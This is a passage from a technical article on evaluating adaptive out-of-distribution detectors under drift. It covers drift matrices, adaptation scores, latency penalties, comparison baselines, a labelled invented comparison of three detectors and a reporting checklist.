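*Continual evaluation for lifelong learning* (2022) recommends measuring a model every few updates and reporting its worst performance as well as its average. But the worst of many noisy measurements can look bad by chance, just as repeated checks make a false alarm more likely. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) simulated 30-day monitoring and found that dividing the permitted error among the checks greatly reduced false alarms but often made real drift harder to detect. In an experiment, the tester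 can instead average each step over several runs before looking for the worst step.

### Carrying drift matrices over to detection

Three measures published in 2026 describe change over time in more detail. They were designed for predictions with a known correct answer, mainly classification, so none counts the cases where a system accepts an input from an unknown class. All three need some changes before they suit OOD detection.

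Holzinger and Colletti call their table of training and test periods a temporal drift matrix. They summarise it with the model's average accuracy on the latest period it trained on, its average accuracy on later periods, and the difference between the two, which they call decay. On the Yearbook portraits, the most accurate networks decayed most. A large convolutional network lost 13.7 percentage points, while a small network with no built-in assumptions about image structure lost 7.1. Choosing the model with the least decay would still have been a mistake, because the convolutional network was much more accurate on later portraits, at 79.0% compared with 62.3%.

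For OOD detection, the tester needs one matrix for false alarms and another for misses. Row i corresponds to the detector saved after step i, including its network, memory and threshold, and column j to the probe set under the conditions of step j. Suppose the detector flags 5% of clear ID images before a period of haze, but the version saved during the haze flags 18% of them. The matrix shows this increase as soon as the saved version is tested, whereas the stream would show it only when clear images returned. Each miss matrix should use the same OOD set throughout, because switching to a harder set can raise the miss rate even if the detector hasn't got worse.

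If the list of known classes grows, whether an image counts as known or unknown depends on the row, just as it depends on the stage of training in the benchmark of Gupta and colleagues. If the classifier learns about foxes on 1 March, a fox photograph belongs in the miss matrix for February's versions, which don't yet know the class, and in the false-alarm matrix for March's.

### Separating slow adaptation from harder data

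A rising miss rate can mean that the detector has failed to adapt, or that the task has become harder for any detector. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Tracking Adaptation Time*, separate these causes by comparing an older model with one trained on current data. If A(t, τ) is the accuracy at time τ of a model trained at time t, their basic ratio is

g(t, τ) = A(t, τ) / A(τ, τ)

with a maximum of 1. Their temporal adaptation score is the model's average accuracy over later periods, divided by the average for models trained in those periods.

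In the Yearbook data, a model from around 1970 was 99% accurate on its own period and 77% accurate on later ones. Its score, which divides its accuracy on later periods by that of models trained on them, was about 90%, so those models must have averaged about 77/0.9 = 86%. Of the 22-point drop, about 13 points came from harder portraits and 9 from the model's failure to adapt.

Iovine and colleagues also define a stability horizon, the furthest period at which g is above a chosen limit. On satellite images, the model with the highest accuracy on its own period (32.8%) had a horizon of 2.9 years, while simple fine-tuning had almost the same accuracy (32.5%) and a horizon of 5.1 years. Under the published formula, a model that fails after one year and recovers in the fifth has a horizon of five years, so a safety test should instead end the horizon at the first failure.

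The drift horizon used by Iovine and colleagues, the time until accumulated changes in accuracy pass a limit, also needs careful interpretation. Fine-tuning had an average horizon of 6.4 years, but for eight of its ten starting years, the changes never passed the limit. Iovine and colleagues recorded those horizons as 7 years, so the average mostly reflects the length of the test.

In OOD detection, the reference for judging an adapted detector is one retrained with full data from the current condition. Both detectors need the same false-alarm rate, and subtracting their miss rates is better than dividing them. If the adapted detector's miss rate rises from 10% to 30% and the retrained detector's is 22%, then 12 points of the increase come from harder conditions and 8 from incomplete adaptation. Ratios of AUROC are misleading because random guessing scores 50%. An AUROC of 55% is 92% of a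 reference value of 60%, but only half as far above chance.

### Counting late decisions

In ordinary tests, the next input arrives only after the method has finished adapting. *Tempora* (Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo, 2026) instead tested nine adaptation methods under 16 kinds of time constraint on 15 kinds of image corruption, for 240 tests. CMF, the most accurate method on ten of the 15 corruptions without a time limit, lost 211 of the 240 tests. In 79, it did worse than a classifier that never adapted.

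When images arrive at a fixed rate, a busy system skips some of them. Tempora then measures

utility = share of batches served × accuracy on those batches

At the fastest rate, ETA was 45.6% accurate but served only 41% of batches, for a utility of 18.7%. AdaBN, which updates only the statistics in the network's normalisation layers, was 31.7% accurate but served 97.2% of batches, for a utility of 30.8%.

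In a second setting, every prediction arrives but loses value with delay. With d the extra delay, λ the normal response time and T the time at which a prediction is worth half its full value, the remaining share is

κ = 1 / (1 + d / (T − λ))

ETA's accuracy was 48.4%. With λ = 39.9 milliseconds and T = 50, the penalty for its extra delay of about 58 milliseconds reduced that figure to 15% of its original value, or 7.2%.

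A third setting limits total adaptation time and then freezes the model. With a one-second limit, five of the six methods that update by gradient descent produced frozen models with 0.1% accuracy, while the classifier that never adapted had 18.2%.

A skipped input affects an OOD detector differently, because the system must still accept or flag it. Let α be the share of inputs the detector scores in time, and let m and a be its miss rate and false-alarm rate on those inputs.

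| Default for unscored inputs | Overall miss rate | Overall false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | αm + (1 − α) | αa |
| Flag | αm | αa + (1 − α) |

Suppose a detector responds in time on α = 41% of inputs, and on those inputs it has a miss rate of m = 20% and a false-alarm rate of a = 5%. Accepting the remaining inputs by default gives an overall miss rate of 67% and a false-alarm rate of 2%. Flagging them by default gives a miss rate of 8% and a false-alarm rate of 61%. A frozen detector that always responds in time, with a miss rate of 36% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, may well be better than either option.

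Penalties for delay should depend on what the system does after the detector flags an input. A delay of a few seconds may be too long for a car but make no difference to a system that collects examples of unknown animals to train on overnight. If adaptation may have to stop early, the tester should also freeze the detector at several points and measure both error rates at each one.

### Comparisons that isolate the benefit of adaptation

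| Run the adaptive detector against | To find out |
|---|---|
| The same trained detector, frozen | The total effect of changes after deployment |
| The same detector with recalibration only | Whether adaptation does more than move the threshold |
| Itself with resets | Whether errors build up, and whether resets erase useful learning |
| A detector retrained with full current data | How much error adaptation could still remove |
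| Itself on a stream without drift | Whether adaptation does harm when nothing changes |
| Itself with other orders and seeds | Whether the result depends on one sequence |

The right frozen detector to compare with MOL is a copy of MOL frozen immediately after training. The frozen energy score in the table above comes from a network trained differently, so comparing it with MOL mixes the effects of training and adaptation.

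Resets matter most in long tests. *RDumb* (2023) found that every adaptation method it tested eventually did worse than a non-adapting model in some settings, and that restoring the original model at regular intervals prevented this. Lim and colleagues later tested the adaptation method ETA on slowly changing corruptions. On the hardest stream, accuracy was 1.3% for the non-adapting classifier, 0.3% for ETA, 9.8% for ETA with regular resets and 17.1% for their own method. Their method resets part of the network when predictions concentrate on too few classes. On the easiest stream, ETA without resets reached 43.2%, compared with 33.9% for the non-adapting classifier, so testing only on that stream would not have revealed ETA's failure on the hardest one.

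The timing of resets also needs testing. For another method, ROID, regular resets raised accuracy on one hard stream from 9.6% to 14.0% when every corruption lasted equally long. When the durations varied at random, the resets lowered accuracy from 16.5% to 16.0%. In OOD detection, a reset may erase what the detector has learned about current OOD inputs, so the tester should measure misses immediately after each reset.

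Testing a detector on a stream without drift can show whether its scores change just because time passes. Mittag and colleagues labelled the later part of fault-free runs as if it contained a fault, so any AUROC well above 50% had to be due to time alone. In their main comparison, they matched scores after a real fault with fault-free scores from the same time steps. One detector's AUROC, which was high when computed the ordinary way, fell to 53.9%. In a drifting stream, AUROC should likewise compare OOD inputs with ID inputs from the same step.

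Tests should vary the order of conditions as well as the random seed. TINS had an FPR95 of 6.8% ± 0.09 over three random orders of the test data, but its average rose to 9.6% when whole OOD datasets came one after another. Lim and colleagues used three orders at three speeds, and ETA's accuracy on the medium stream was 19.0% ± 6.9, a spread large enough that it should be reported. *Respecting Modality Gap in Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026) adds two extreme orders, with all ID images first or all OOD images first. Every detector should run on the same streams, so that the tester can calculate the difference between detectors within each run and report how much it varies across runs.

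Equal access means every detector gets the same training data, known-ID samples, labels and chances to tune its settings. If an adaptive detector gets 100 known-ID samples per step, the recalibrated one should get them too. Access to OOD data matters even more. In *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, one fitted detector (2026) missed 4.98% of ImageNet's OOD samples in the usual test, but 35.32% when the OOD data were held out from fitting.

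Detectors may join a live test at different times, and an earlier period may have been easier. *LiveHouse-TS* (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a continuously updated forecasting test, excludes tasks issued before a model joined. Similarly, a fair comparison of two OOD detectors would use only inputs that arrived after both were running.

### An invented comparison

This table shows invented percentages for three detectors over four periods of equal length. The recalibrated detector always has a 5% false-alarm rate, while the frozen and adaptive detectors keep their original thresholds. Recalibration doesn't change AUROC, so the frozen and recalibrated detectors share an AUROC column.

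| Period | AUROC, frozen or recalibrated | AUROC, adaptive | False alarms: frozen / recalibrated / adaptive | Misses: frozen / recalibrated / adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 98.3 | 98.3 | 5.0 / 5.0 / 5.0 | 8.8 / 8.8 / 8.8 |
| Light haze | 96.1 | 98.3 | 12.6 / 5.0 / 1.2 | 8.8 / 19.6 / 22.5 |
| Thick haze | 92.1 | 98.3 | 25.9 / 5.0 / 0.3 | 8.8 / 36.1 / 39.9 |
| Clear again | 98.3 | 92.1 | 5.0 / 5.0 / 1.6 | 8.8 / 8.8 / 55.8 |
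| Mean | 96.2 | 96.8 | 12.1 / 5.0 / 2.0 | 8.8 / 18.3 / 31.7 |

The adaptive detector has the best mean AUROC and the fewest false alarms, but it also misses the most OOD inputs. When clear images return, it misses more than half of the OOD inputs.

AUROC helps explain why. In thick haze it is still 98.3%, so the detector separates ID from OOD inputs well, but its threshold is too low. If the scores are normally distributed with equal spread, recalibration would cut the miss rate from 39.9% to 8.8%. When clear images return, AUROC drops to 92.1%, and recalibration would still leave a miss rate of 36.1% because the updates have damaged the score itself. The obvious next test is an adaptive detector with both recalibration and resets.

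Which of the three is best depends on the cost of a miss. With 10,000 inputs per period and 1% of them OOD, the totals are:

| Detector | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 35 | 4,807 |
| Recalibrated | 73 | 1,980 |
| Adaptive | 127 | 806 |

The adaptive detector causes the least total harm if a miss is less than about 22 times as harmful as a false alarm. Recalibration causes the least if a miss is 22 to 74 times as harmful, and the frozen detector causes the least above 74 times. The detector with the highest mean AUROC would probably be the worst choice in a system where a miss can injure someone.

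### Reporting checklist

1. Describe the stream, the OOD share at each step and what the detector should flag.
2. Log each input's arrival time, score, decision, threshold and detector version before the detector learns from it.
3. Plot false-alarm and miss rates at the threshold in force for every step, with a separate miss rate for each OOD set.
4. Calculate AUROC within each step, and give the mean, worst and final values of every measurement.
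5. Report the classifier's accuracy on accepted ID inputs together with the share accepted.
6. Give the median recovery delay, in inputs and in hours, and the number of runs that never recovered.
7. Compare the first and last visits to each recurring condition, and say how many visits there were.
8. Count the labels and known-ID samples, and say whether they served for training, setting the threshold or measurement.
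9. State the hardware and the times for training, updating and responding. Count late inputs according to the system's default.
10. Include the frozen, recalibrated, reset and retrained detectors, and a stream without drift.
11. List the data each detector could use, including any OOD data used for tuning.
12. Repeat the test with several orders, speeds and seeds, and report the spread of the differences between detectors.
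13. Convert the error rates into expected numbers of misses and false alarms, and give the cost ratio at which the preferred detector changes.
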